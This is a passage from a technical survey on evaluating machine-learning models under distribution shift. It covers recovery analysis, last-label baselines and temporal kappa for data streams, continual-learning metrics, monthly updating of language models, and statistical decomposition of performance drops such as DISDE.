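*MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which several agents learn together by trial and error, holds difficulty constant by repeating the same sequence of tasks ten times. One of its measures divides the reward an agent reaches at the end of a later repetition by the reward it reached the first time. A ratio below 1 means that the agent did worse on an identical task. Since the agent had already practised that task, one would expect a ratio of at least 1, so a decline is more convincing evidence of failure to adapt than it would be on a new task.

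*Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a separate test task for each snapshot of a network. It adds random offsets to the snapshot's own predictions and trains the network to match the result. It measures plasticity as the share of the initial error that the network can remove in a fixed number of steps. The initial error depends only on the offsets, so all snapshots start with equal error, regardless of how far earlier training moved their predictions. Some offsets could still be harder for one snapshot to learn than for another.

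### Recovery analysis

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2015), in *Recovery Analysis for Adaptive Learning from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, let the difficulty change but measure it directly. They run the same learning method on three streams in parallel. Pure stream A follows one distribution throughout, and pure stream B follows another. The drifting stream takes each example from A with probability λ(t) and from B otherwise, where

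λ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(4(t − t₀) / w))

The probability starts near 1 and ends near 0. The midpoint of the change is t₀, and w controls how long the change takes. The accuracy on pure stream B shows how well the method can do on the new data when it has never learned anything else.

Shaker and Hüllermeier summarize the recovery with two numbers. Let t₁ be the time when accuracy on the drifting stream falls below 95% of the accuracy on A, t₂ the time when it climbs back to 95% of the accuracy on B, and T the length of the stream. Then

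duration = (t₂ − t₁) / T

maximum performance loss = the largest value over time of (S(t) − C(t)) / S(t)

Here C(t) is the accuracy on the drifting stream and S(t) is the lower of the two pure-stream accuracies at that time.

In the following invented example, the streams contain 10,000 examples.

| Examples seen | Pure stream A | Pure stream B | Drifting stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 90% | 80% | 90% |
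| 4,500 | 90% | 80% | 84% |
| 5,000 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 5,500 | 90% | 80% | 68% |
| 6,000 | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| 6,500 | 90% | 80% | 77% |
| 7,000 | 90% | 80% | 80% |

The first threshold is 95% of 90%, or 85.5%, and the learner is below it at 4,500 examples. The second is 95% of 80%, or 76%, and the learner is above it again at 6,500. The duration is 2,000 / 10,000 = 0.2. The maximum performance loss is (80 − 60) / 80 = 0.25. The comparison with pure stream B shows that the learner recovered completely and that the new data were 10 points harder for this method. Someone who saw only the drifting stream might conclude that the learner never recovered, because it ended 10 points below its original accuracy.

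### When the transition itself is harder

The lowest point can still overstate the learner's failure, because a mixture of two distributions can be harder than either alone. Shaker and Hüllermeier address this with a lower limit on the best achievable accuracy during the change. A model suited to A gets at least its usual accuracy on the share of examples from A, and at worst gets everything from B wrong. The same reasoning applies to a model suited to B. The better of the two is therefore guaranteed an accuracy of

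max{λ(t) × (accuracy on A), (1 − λ(t)) × (accuracy on B)}

Halfway through the change in the invented example, this is max{45%, 40%} = 45%. The best achievable accuracy is somewhere above that, so the learner's 60% might be far below it or close to it.

One of their experiments shows how large the effect can be. They used a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms and made pure stream B by swapping the two labels. Halfway through the change, identical mushrooms are equally likely to have either label, so no model can exceed 50% accuracy. Accuracy on the pure streams can be close to 100%, so even a perfect learner would then have a maximum performance loss of about 0.5. A sudden switch avoids the problem because it has no mixed phase.

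Shaker and Hüllermeier tested six learning methods on slow, moderate and sudden changes. IBLStreams, which stores past examples and predicts from the most similar ones, recovered in every experiment. The accuracy of a method based on decision trees dropped severely on the mushrooms but recovered. It never recovered on a dataset of 683 breast-cancer cases, again with swapped labels. Swapping labels should make the new task exactly as hard as the old one. But a learner that switches to stream B partway through has seen fewer examples of it than the learner on pure stream B, and Shaker and Hüllermeier suggest that the stream was too short to rebuild the tree. A new learner started at the change would have been a fairer comparison.

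FLEXFIS, a method for predicting numbers, often failed to recover when the second task was harder than the first, but recovered when the order was reversed. The added difficulty does not explain this failure, because FLEXFIS was compared with its own results on the harder task alone. Like the ratios of Iovine and colleagues, these results do not show which method is most accurate.

Shaker and Hüllermeier describe their streams as "semi-synthetic" because the examples are real but the change is not. Some of the changes they propose are plausible, such as moving from ratings of red wine to ratings of white wine, but reversing every label does not often happen in practice. *How well does Classification Accuracy capture Concept Drift Detection Quality?* (2026) notes that researchers use artificial streams because they need to know exactly when the change occurs, although such streams may not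 represent real data reliably.

*AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes a hidden rule while language-model agents are working on a task. Accuracy dropped immediately after the change, and the six models that had learned the first rule ended 6.9 to 19.2 points below their own earlier level. Although the time of the change is known, this comparison alone cannot rule out that the second rule was harder to discover. The missing baseline is the accuracy of agents that face the second rule from the start.

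*Tracking Drift* (2026), a study of agents that learn by trial and error, uses two kinds of baseline. Its drop-area ratio measures the total performance lost to change against a matching run in which nothing changes. Its recovery time is how long an agent takes to return to its level before the change, so an agent could adapt fully to a harder environment and still appear never to recover.

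## Scoring models that keep learning as data arrive

Researchers can control the difficulty of a data stream only when they build it themselves. The usual way of scoring a model that keeps learning does not account for the uncontrolled difficulty of natural streams, such as market prices or uploaded photographs.

### Predicting each item before learning from it

In test-then-train evaluation, the learner predicts the label of each item as it arrives. The evaluator then reveals the correct label, records whether the prediction was right, and lets the learner update on the item. Every item serves first as a test and then as a training example, so there is no need to set data aside. The share of correct predictions is the online accuracy:

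online accuracy after T items = (1/T) × Σₜ aₜ

where aₜ is 1 if the prediction for item t was right and 0 otherwise. *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees* (2026) calls this procedure standard practice in stream learning. Neural networks usually learn from batches, so *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) scores each batch before training on it.

A learner that keeps up with changes should have high online accuracy, but its accuracy also falls when labels become noisier, as a fixed model's does. Accuracy is harder to interpret in streams because neighbouring items often have the same label. If a label matches the one before it 95% of the time, a rule that always repeats the last label is 95% accurate without using any inputs. If labels later match only 80% of the time, the rule's accuracy falls by 15 points, even if the relation between inputs and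 labels has not changed.

### The electricity stream

A popular test of adaptation uses 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia, from May 1996 to December 1998. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours. The data changed with consumption habits and the seasons, and the market expanded to include neighbouring areas.

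Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, report that repeating the last label is 85.3% accurate on this stream. Only 6 of the 18 published results they collected were better, and the highest of those came from a subset of the data. In an earlier note, *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation* (2013), Žliobaitė calculated that the rule would be 51% accurate if the labels were independent, since 58% of them are "down" and 0.58² + 0.42² = 0.51. The rule scores higher than that because the actual labels come in long runs.

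Scoring a model while it keeps learning can make a useless drift detector look effective. Many stream learners restart their training when a detector signals that the data have changed. Žliobaitė considered a learner that ignores the inputs, predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts at random. With no restarts, it always predicts "down" and scores 58%. With a restart after every item, it repeats the last label and scores 85%. Between these extremes, accuracy rises as random restarts become more frequent.

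Žliobaitė and colleagues found the same effect in a classifier that does use the inputs. They also shuffled the inputs within each class but kept the labels in their original order, which was meant to remove the drift and keep the runs of identical labels. Random alarms still raised accuracy. When they shuffled the whole stream, which also broke up the runs, false alarms lowered accuracy because each restart discards useful training data.

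A learner can follow a run of identical labels just by repeating the last label, so following the run is no evidence that the learner has updated what it has learned about the inputs. This is true even though each run can be described as a brief label shift, and following it as adaptation.

Recent papers still use this stream. *AIBL* (2026) tests online adaptation on its last 35,312 records. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate that settles at about 14.6%, and suggests that the model's ability to adapt may explain why the error rate shows no abrupt drifts. However, simply predicting that each label will be the same as the previous one gives an error rate of 14.7%. The two set-ups may differ, but a steady error rate at that level is weak evidence that the model is adapting.

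### The temporal kappa statistic

Žliobaitė and colleagues propose measuring how far a learner improves on the last-label rule. With p for the learner's accuracy and p_last for the rule's accuracy, their temporal kappa is

κ_temporal = (p − p_last) / (1 − p_last)

A perfect learner scores 1, one that only matches the rule scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. In the 2013 note, Leveraging Bagging, a method that combines many decision trees, was 88.6% accurate on the electricity stream. Its temporal kappa is

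(0.886 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853) = 0.22

so it made 22% fewer errors than the rule. That was the best of the methods tested in the note. In the 2014 experiments, which used five input variables instead of six, even Leveraging Bagging did worse than repeating the last label.

Temporal kappa can be misleading when one label is very common. In a dataset of daily ozone levels, about 97% of days are normal. Always predicting "normal" is therefore about 97% accurate, while repeating the previous day's label is about 95% accurate, so a classifier that has learned nothing gets a temporal kappa of about 0.4. To address this, Žliobaitė and colleagues take the geometric mean of temporal kappa and Cohen's kappa, counting negative values as zero. Cohen's kappa compares a classifier with random guesses made in the same proportions as its predictions. Always predicting "normal" has a Cohen's kappa of 0, so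 its combined score is also 0.

Neither kappa corrects for noisier labels. In the circle example, the labels are independent and evenly split, so repeating the last label is 50% accurate. A learner that fails to follow the rotating line scores 80%, which gives a temporal kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.6. The best possible learner on the noisy stream also scores 80%, so its temporal kappa is the same.

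### Near-future accuracy

In *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) found similar runs in two much larger streams of photographs. One has 460,000 pictures of landmarks in the order they might reach Wikimedia Commons, with 10,788 possible labels. The other has 39 million Flickr pictures, and the task is to identify which of 713 places each one shows.

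The team tested a "blind" classifier, which ignores the pictures and predicts the most common of the last few labels. It was 50% accurate on the landmarks, using only the last label, and 17% accurate on Flickr, using the last ten. The team gives random baselines of 0.01% for the landmarks and 2% for Flickr. The blind classifier presumably does better because people upload several pictures of the same place together.

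A neural network can also exploit these runs, even if nobody designed it to. Hammoud and colleagues trained the same kind of network on either the newest pictures or a random sample of all the pictures so far. The last column shows how well the final network did on test pictures from the whole stream.

| Stream | Training pictures | Online accuracy | Accuracy on the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
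| Landmarks | Newest | 78% | 7% |
| Landmarks | Random sample | 34% | 42% |
| Flickr | Newest | 24% | 1% |
| Flickr | Random sample | 14% | 18% |

Judged by online accuracy, the networks trained on the newest pictures adapted far better. Their poor results on the whole stream do not disprove this, since a learner could adapt quickly and forget just as quickly. To find out, Hammoud and colleagues tested each network on slightly later pictures, after the run had ended. Near-future accuracy replaces the next item with the one S places after it:

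aₜ = 1 if the model that has learned from items 1 to t correctly labels item t + 1 + S, and 0 otherwise

S is the shortest delay at which the blind classifier does about as well as random guessing, because a longer delay would leave more time for real changes in the data. It is 256 pictures for the landmarks and 16,384 for Flickr.

With this delay, the landmark networks trained on the newest pictures lost most of their accuracy. The networks trained on random samples scored about the same as before and were now well ahead. So most of the apparent advantage in adapting that came with training on the newest pictures had been due to the runs.

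Because of the delay, near-future accuracy misses some useful adaptation. If a festival fills Flickr with 10,000 pictures of one city, adjusting to them is useful, but it doesn't raise near-future accuracy because the festival is over before the test. The delay also doesn't correct for harder pictures. It allows a fair comparison of two learners on the same stream, but a fall in one learner's near-future accuracy over time could still come from either failure to adapt or harder pictures.

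### Intransigence, forgetting and forward transfer

Continual-learning researchers often divide a data stream into tasks and test the learner on held-out examples after each one. *Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* (2025) points out that average accuracy over all the tasks so far combines how well the learner handles the current task with how much it remembers of the old ones. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues had proposed separate measures for the two in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (2018).

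Intransigence is the inability to learn a new task. Let A(t, τ) be the learner's accuracy on task τ after it has learned tasks 1 to t in order. Let J(τ) be the accuracy on task τ of a reference model trained on the data from tasks 1 to τ all at once. Then

intransigence on task τ = J(τ) − A(τ, τ)

This is an adaptation gap for an updating learner, with a jointly trained model as the reference. Forgetting instead compares the learner with its own past:

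forgetting of task τ after task t = (highest earlier accuracy on task τ) − A(t, τ)

Forward transfer is how much earlier tasks help with a task that the learner has not yet trained on. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017) measures it against b(τ), the accuracy of a randomly initialized network:

forward transfer to task τ = A(τ − 1, τ) − b(τ)

The following invented scores are all for task 3.

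| Model tested on task 3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Untrained network | 50% |
| Learner just before task 3 | 60% |
| Learner just after task 3 | 75% |
| Learner after task 5 | 70% |
| Reference model trained on tasks 1 to 3 together | 85% |

Forward transfer is 10 points (60 minus 50), intransigence is 10 points (85 minus 75) and forgetting is 5 points (75 minus 70). Noisier labels in task 3 would lower both scores used to calculate intransigence and both used to calculate forgetting, so much of the effect cancels. They would lower the 60% but not the untrained network's 50%, so forward transfer would fall even if the earlier tasks were just as useful.

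"Forward transfer" has a second meaning. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) defines it as the learner's accuracy on a task just after training on it, minus the accuracy of a model trained only on that task. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) keeps the 2017 meaning, and results under the two definitions are not comparable.

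Chaudhry and colleagues showed why measuring forgetting is not enough by itself. They divided a set of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, and the model had to classify each image as one of the digits seen so far. The table shows results after the fifth task. EWC here is an improved version of the method that penalizes changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.

| Learner | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
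|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| EWC | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| EWC with 10 stored examples per earlier digit | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

EWC forgot little, but its accuracy on the newest digits was 77 points below the reference model's. Storing a few old examples made it forget slightly more and learn the new digits much better.

Low intransigence can also be misleading. On a harder image dataset with ten tasks of ten classes, a model fine-tuned with stored examples had an intransigence of −0.30, meaning that it beat the reference model by 30 points on the newest classes. But its average accuracy was 12.9% and its forgetting was 0.64. It probably predicted the newest labels too often, which helps when every test picture has one of them. A bias towards recent labels also raised online accuracy on the photograph streams.

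The reference model has another weakness if the correct labels change over time. In the rotating circle stream, a line trained equally on old and new data could end up halfway between the two rules and score 87.5% on the new data. A learner that adapted fully would score 95%, so its intransigence would be −7.5 points.

These measures test the learner without giving it further examples. Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026), in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, object that this demands perfect recall across many tasks. They propose testing the learner after it has seen a few examples, which can show how quickly it learns or relearns a task.

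### Updating language models month by month

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison of updating and retraining in *TiC-LM*. In their benchmark, a language model receives 114 monthly collections of Common Crawl web text, dated May 2013 to July 2024, one at a time. It first trains on 110 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the first month. The rest of the token budget is split equally among the other 113 months. Most experiments used models with 3 billion parameters.

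The team tested the models from each stage on text from every month, which produces a train-by-test table of losses. Some months are harder to predict than others, so they subtracted the loss of a reference model trained from scratch on all 114 months:

regret(i, j) = (loss on month j after training up to month i) − (reference model's loss on month j)

A regret of 0.016 means a perplexity about 1.6% higher than the reference model's. Although the name is similar, this regret differs from dynamic regret, which is measured against the best possible choice in each round.

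The alternative to updating was to train a new model from scratch about every two years, seven in all, and use the most recent one for each month. The table gives average regret, so lower is better.

| Method | Total training tokens | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update on new text only | 440 billion | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| Update on half new, half old text | 440 billion | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
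| Update on half new, half old text | 220 billion | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.171 |
| Retrain every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

(Both half-and-half runs also lowered the maximum learning rate from month to month.)

With 440 billion tokens, the half-and-half method predicted current text better than the retrained series and earlier text almost as well, for 62% less computation. Part of its advantage on current text came from being more up to date, since a model in the retrained series could be almost two years old when tested. The saving depends on needing a good model throughout the decade. A developer who needed only one model, in July 2024, could have retrained once on 220 billion tokens, using half the computation of the updating run. An updating run with the same number of tokens as a retrained model of the same date still performed worse than that model.

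The best amount of old text depended on the subject. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on the documentation of two programming libraries, NumPy (released in 1995) and PyTorch (released in 2016). Replacing half of the new text with old text reduced current regret on NumPy from 0.070 to 0.038 but raised it on PyTorch from −0.002 to 0.032. Much of the old web text predated PyTorch.

On 22 tests of general ability, which do not change over time, the updated models in the main comparison had a small but persistent shortfall. They scored between 48.8% and 50.1%, while the model retrained on all months scored 50.6%. To investigate, Li and colleagues trained the May 2013 model on all the remaining months at once. It scored 49.9%, so the early start on 2013 text might account for some of the shortfall, although the differences are small.

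### What each yardstick costs and cancels

| Yardstick | Cost | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last label | Almost nothing | Easy data due to runs of one label | Noisier labels and harder inputs |
| Joint training on all data so far | One new model per task or period | Much of the noise and class overlap in the test data | Conflicts between old and new data, and any tendency to favour recent labels |
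| One full retraining at the end | One large training run | Most differences in difficulty between periods | The same conflicts, and the advantage of having seen later data |

The compute needed for joint training grows quickly. If a developer built a new reference model each month and trained it once through every month to date, 114 months would require training on 1 + 2 + … + 114 = 6,555 months' worth of data. Training a single model at the end requires only 114. That saving makes the comparison practical for language models, although on early months the final model has the same benefit of hindsight as Lazaridou and colleagues' control model.

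The reference model is also not always a good guide to what was achievable. On documentation for earlier versions of PyTorch, updating on new text alone gave a regret of −0.020, which means the updated models did better than the reference model, even though training on later data should have helped it there. The reference model's training was spread evenly over all months, including those before PyTorch's release.

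On a photograph stream with both runs of same-label pictures and harder pictures, a developer could combine two of the measures by having the learner and a jointly trained model label the same pictures after Hammoud and colleagues' delay. The delay would remove the benefit of runs, and the jointly trained model's accuracy would indicate how hard the pictures were. But the developer would have to retrain that model for every point in the stream being scored.

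## Splitting a performance drop statistically, without retraining

A hospital may have enough labelled patients from this year to test its old model but too few to train a new one. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) introduces a method for this situation, Distribution Shift Decomposition (DISDE). It divides the rise in the old model's error among three kinds of change in the data, without retraining the model.

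### The three terms of DISDE

Let R_old(x) be the old model's average error on old examples with input x, and R_new(x) its average error on new examples with the same input. If the relation between inputs and labels has not changed, the two are equal at every x. The overall error can then change only because some inputs have become more common and others rarer.

Comparing R_old(x) with R_new(x) makes sense only for inputs that occur in both periods. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution, which gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both:

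shared(x) ∝ old(x) × new(x) / (old(x) + new(x))

Here old(x) and new(x) are the frequencies of input x in the two periods. An input that is missing from either period has a shared frequency of zero. With E for an average over the named distribution, the rise in error is the sum of three terms:

harder mix = E_shared[R_old] − E_old[R_old]

changed relation = E_shared[R_new − R_old]

unfamiliar inputs = E_new[R_new] − E_shared[R_new]

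The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms always add up to the total change. The harder-mix term is large when the inputs common to both periods include more of those the model already got wrong. The changed-relation term compares old and new errors on the same mix of inputs. The unfamiliar-input term is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the old data.

Suppose a company trains a classifier to decide which department should pay each invoice. At first all invoices are typed or handwritten, but later some suppliers send photographs. (The numbers are invented.)

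| Invoice | Share of old data | Share of new data | Share of shared distribution | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 80% | 40% | 67% | 5% | 5% |
| Handwritten | 20% | 40% | 33% | 20% | 35% |
| Photographed | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 45% |

The model's error rises from 8% to 25%. On the shared mix of invoices, its error would be 10% at the old error rates and 15% at the new ones. Of the 17-point rise, 2 points therefore come from a harder mix, 5 from a changed relation and 10 from unfamiliar inputs.

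Photographs account for only 6 of those last 10 points. The other 4 come from handwritten invoices making up an even larger share of the new data than of the shared distribution. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the division between the harder-mix and unfamiliar-input terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

### Estimating the terms

Nobody can collect examples from the shared distribution, so Cai and colleagues reweight the examples they have:

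1. Measure the old model's error on labelled examples from each period, leaving out any used to train it.
2. Pool the two sets and train a second classifier, the domain classifier, to predict from an input alone which period it came from.
3. Weight each old example by the predicted probability that it is new, and each new example by the predicted probability that it is old. (If the sets differ in size, the weights need a correction.)
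4. Calculate the weighted average error on each set. These are the estimates of E_shared[R_old] and E_shared[R_new].
5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three terms.

In the invoice example, with equal numbers of old and new invoices, the probability that an invoice is new is one in three if it is typed, two in three if it is handwritten, and one if it is photographed. Photographed invoices therefore get zero weight when the new examples are reweighted. The domain classifier needs only the examples' dates, not their labels.

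To see how precise the results are, Cai and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

### Predicting employment in another state

The method works the same way for two places as for two periods. In their main case study, Cai and colleagues trained a model on 2018 census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. It was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. They deliberately left education out of the model's inputs, although it affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. People with the same inputs therefore had different chances of having a job in the two states.

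In two further experiments, Cai and colleagues trained models on samples with biased ages and tested them on the general population. The first sample included only people aged 25 or under, and the second overrepresented that group. The table gives the rise in error in percentage points.

| Change | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.78 | 6.29 | 1.35 | 8.42 |
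| Only young people to everyone | 0.23 | −0.01 | 17.21 | 17.43 |
| Mostly young people to everyone | 2.03 | 0.27 | 5.15 | 7.45 |

In all three, the largest term matched the change the researchers had built in. For Maryland, the changed-relation term had a standard error of about one point, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers added education and retrained on West Virginia data alone, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The decomposition had shown only the type of problem, and an analyst would have needed to know something about employment to think of adding education.

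### How the terms relate to adaptation and difficulty

The harder-mix term only roughly matches a difficulty change, and the unfamiliar-input term only roughly matches an adaptation gap, as the scores of the retrained models in the two age experiments show. The harder-mix term resembles a difficulty change because the later data contain more of the inputs that the model already found hard. The unfamiliar-input term resembles an adaptation gap that more training data might close.

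For the model trained only on young people, unfamiliar inputs account for almost all of the 17-point rise in error. But when Cai and colleagues trained a new model on more people of all ages, accuracy on the general population rose only from 66% to 73%, recovering 7 of the 17 points. Measured against this new model, the other 10 points arise because the general population is harder to predict. This is plausible because most people aged 25 or under are still in school and their employment is easier to predict.

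For the model trained mostly on young people, giving more weight to the older people already in the training data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. This 11-point gain is larger than the entire drop, so even the 2 points attributed to a harder mix were recoverable. The old model had learned too little about older people. A harder mix counts as a change in difficulty only if the old model already handled the harder inputs about as well as any model could.

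The 80% is also a reason to doubt the 73%, because both are scores on the general population. If 80% was achievable in the first experiment too, the adaptation gap there was 14 points and the difficulty change was about 3 points.

The changed-relation term is the hardest to interpret, because a new rule and noisier labels can both raise it. In the invoice example, it could be 5 points because the company moved some suppliers to another department or because clerks began recording the wrong department more often. Distinguishing the two causes would require fitting a model to current data, as with the rotating and noisy circle streams.

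Cleaner labels can also offset the effect of a new rule, so the old model may be out of date even when the changed-relation term is small. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark for models of tabular data, describes how a model's scores can improve over time because the outcome becomes less noisy, even though a model trained on data from the later period would have scored better still. Its example is a dataset about loan defaults.

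Some applied work attributes the ambiguous part of a drop to a stale model. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) studies credit-scoring models that become worse at separating good borrowers from bad ones. It first tests whether a change in the composition of the population or in the distribution of the inputs explains the decline, then attributes any remainder to "intrinsic model degradation". But if defaults had become harder for every model to predict, for example in a recession, the remainder would include that loss too.

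*Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) comes closer to separating the two causes. Its method, SGShift, searches for an update to the old model that recovers the lost performance using as few features as possible. Any accuracy the update recovers on fresh data was not lost to noise. The remaining loss might be due to noise, or the update might have been too simple to recover it. The paper also cites evidence that changes in the relation between features and labels are the main cause of performance loss in a wide range of real examples, so the ambiguous term may often be the largest.

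### Attribution by variable

DISDE can indicate that the mix of patients has changed without identifying which characteristics matter. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, added that detail. They first divide the inputs into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and other variables, such as diagnoses. They then replace the old data with the new in three stages and record the change in error at each:

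1. the distribution of the baseline variables
2. the distribution of the other variables among people with the same baseline
3. the relation between all the inputs and the outcome

The last two stages also get a breakdown by variable. For each set of variables s, Feng and colleagues imagine that only those variables had changed, and calculate how well this would explain the differences between groups of people:

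value(s) = 1 − E[(Δₛ − Δ)²] / E[Δ²]

Here Δ is the actual change in error for a group, and Δₛ is the change expected if only the variables in s had shifted. A value of 1 means s explains the whole pattern. A variable's importance is its Shapley value, the average amount it adds to the value of every possible set of other variables. Since the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of variables, the researchers estimate the average from a random sample of sets.

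They also provide confidence intervals for all these quantities. The calculation relies on several machine-learning models whose errors would bias the results, so they add a correction. In simulations, the coverage of the corrected 90% intervals approached 90% as the sample grew, but the coverage of the uncorrected intervals did not.

In one case study, Feng and colleagues examined a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was 70% accurate on patients in general but only 53% accurate on those with heart failure. Most of the drop came from a change in the inputs. Comparing each variable's average between the two groups helped little, because nearly all of them differed significantly. The decomposition singled out two diagnoses: drug-induced or toxic conditions, and mental and substance-use disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible, since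 more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. Even with 3,750 observations from each group, the confidence intervals did not establish which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

The breakdown by variable does not show why a relation changed. Feng and colleagues note that a variable can be important in the changed-relation part of the decomposition because its real connection with the outcome changed, because of measurement error or a new definition of the outcome, or because the data omit something relevant.

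### Attribution for time series

Some inputs are sequences, such as a patient's blood pressure over 24 hours. Two patients can have the same average blood pressure even if one is steady and the other is deteriorating. *Going Beyond Static* (Liu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution to such data with a framework called Time-Series Shift Attribution (TSSA).

The framework first summarizes each sequence by properties such as its average, trend, short-term variability and number of abrupt changes. These summaries are useful only if they relate to the model's mistakes, so Liu and colleagues check how well another model can predict the mistakes from them. They then give each property S a score:

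score(S) = E[R_new(everything except S) − R_old(everything except S)]

This compares the model's errors on old and new patients who are alike in everything except S. The estimate combines a domain classifier with models that predict the errors, and it is reliable in large samples if either the classifier or the error models are accurate.

These scores overlap, because a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes affects the score of every property. Unlike the terms of DISDE, they are therefore not shares of the total drop, and they are better suited to ranking possible causes than to dividing up the drop.

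In one case study, Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict whether intensive-care patients needed a ventilator. They trained it on the first 24 hours of patients' records and tested it on the second 24 hours of different patients' records. Accuracy fell from 93.7% to 81.3%. The ten properties with the highest scores all described how measurements behaved over time, and none described the patients' demographics.

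To check this, Liu and colleagues tested the model on the new patients' first 24 hours. Accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, which confirmed that the move from the first day to the second caused nearly all of the 12.4-point drop. But the comparison does not show whether the model was poorly suited to the second day or whether ventilator use on that day is harder to predict. A model trained on second-day records would have helped answer that.

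### Overlap, features and labels

All three methods depend on the two periods having inputs in common. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid if there is no overlap. If there is too little, the estimates depend on a handful of examples with large weights. A domain classifier can also pick up differences that are irrelevant to the task. If a clinic changed its file format between the two periods and the format was among the inputs, the classifier could identify the period of every record, leaving no comparable records.

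Liu and colleagues handle poor overlap by dropping examples whose inputs make it almost certain which period they came from. This makes the estimates more stable but leaves out the most unfamiliar new examples, on which an old model may perform worst. Feng and colleagues assume overlap and suggest, as a future extension, restricting the comparison to inputs that occur in both periods.

With images and text, the result depends on how the researcher represents the inputs. Two photographs almost never match pixel for pixel, so Cai and colleagues compared features from the next-to-last layer of the model they were examining. They tested the method on the WILDS satellite photographs with two networks, one trained in the ordinary way and one trained with DANN, a method that teaches a network to produce features that look alike in the old and new images. The table again gives the rise in error in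 percentage points.

| Network | Harder mix | Changed relation | Unfamiliar inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.82 | −0.04 | 4.62 | 7.40 |
| DANN | 0.25 | 5.29 | 1.49 | 7.03 |

Both networks had the same photographs and labels and a similar total drop, but the explanations for the drop are nearly opposite. DANN made the features of the two periods harder to tell apart, so less of the drop could be attributed to a change in the inputs. Cai and colleagues use this result to explain why DANN did no better than ordinary training on the new images. It also means that "the relation changed" describes a particular set of features, not the photographs themselves.

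For ordinary training, DISDE's numbers are close to those from Koh and colleagues' mixed model, which gave a difficulty change of 2.3 points and an adaptation gap of 4.4 points on the same dataset. This agreement is not enough to conclude that DISDE recovered the right split without a reference model, because the DANN results show how much the split depends on the features, and in the age experiments DISDE's terms did not match the effect of retraining.

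These methods also need some current labels to measure R_new. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) monitors changes in how a model uses its inputs, which requires no labels. According to the paper, this approach cannot detect a changed relation between inputs and outcomes, and predictions of performance loss without labels are reasonably reliable only under specific assumptions, such as that this relation has stayed the same.

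DISDE also compares only two datasets at a time, and it works only for scores that average a loss over individual examples, so it cannot directly explain a fall in F1 or in the accuracy of the worst region. It is still in use. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025), for example, applied it to a recent model for tabular data through the open-source package WhyShift.

### When attribution is worth more than a retrained model

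Attribution is most useful when a developer has the resources to test a model on current data but not to train one, or has to choose between repairs. If the mix of familiar inputs has changed, the developer can try reweighting the old training data, which takes few resources. If the inputs are unfamiliar, it may help to collect labels for those inputs in particular. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, it may help to look for a missing variable or collect new labels more broadly.

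Splitting the drop statistically can also reveal faults that retraining would hide. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) developed a method called SHIFT that tests whether any sizeable subgroup has suffered a large loss, then looks for variables that could explain it. They consider such yes-or-no tests more practical with limited data than estimating every variable's contribution. They applied SHIFT to a readmission model whose accuracy dropped by 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one serving poorer patients. The number of emergency-department visits best explained the loss. SHIFT flagged changes in both its distribution and its relation to the outcome, which can be a sign that the two hospitals define it differently.

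The researchers confirmed that this variable had been extracted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer showed a significant subgroup loss from changed inputs. A model retrained at the second hospital might have learned to work with the inconsistent variable. The comparison would then have shown an adaptation gap, and the hospital might have kept retraining to compensate for a data error.

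Attribution can also make retraining more precise. Singh and colleagues took a model that predicts public health insurance coverage and moved it from Nebraska to Louisiana, where its AUC was 69.2%. Retraining it for everyone on all variables raised the AUC to 73.0%. Updating it only for the affected subgroup, using the demographic variables that SHIFT had identified, raised it to 74.8%. The confidence intervals for the two updates overlap, so the advantage of the targeted update is uncertain.

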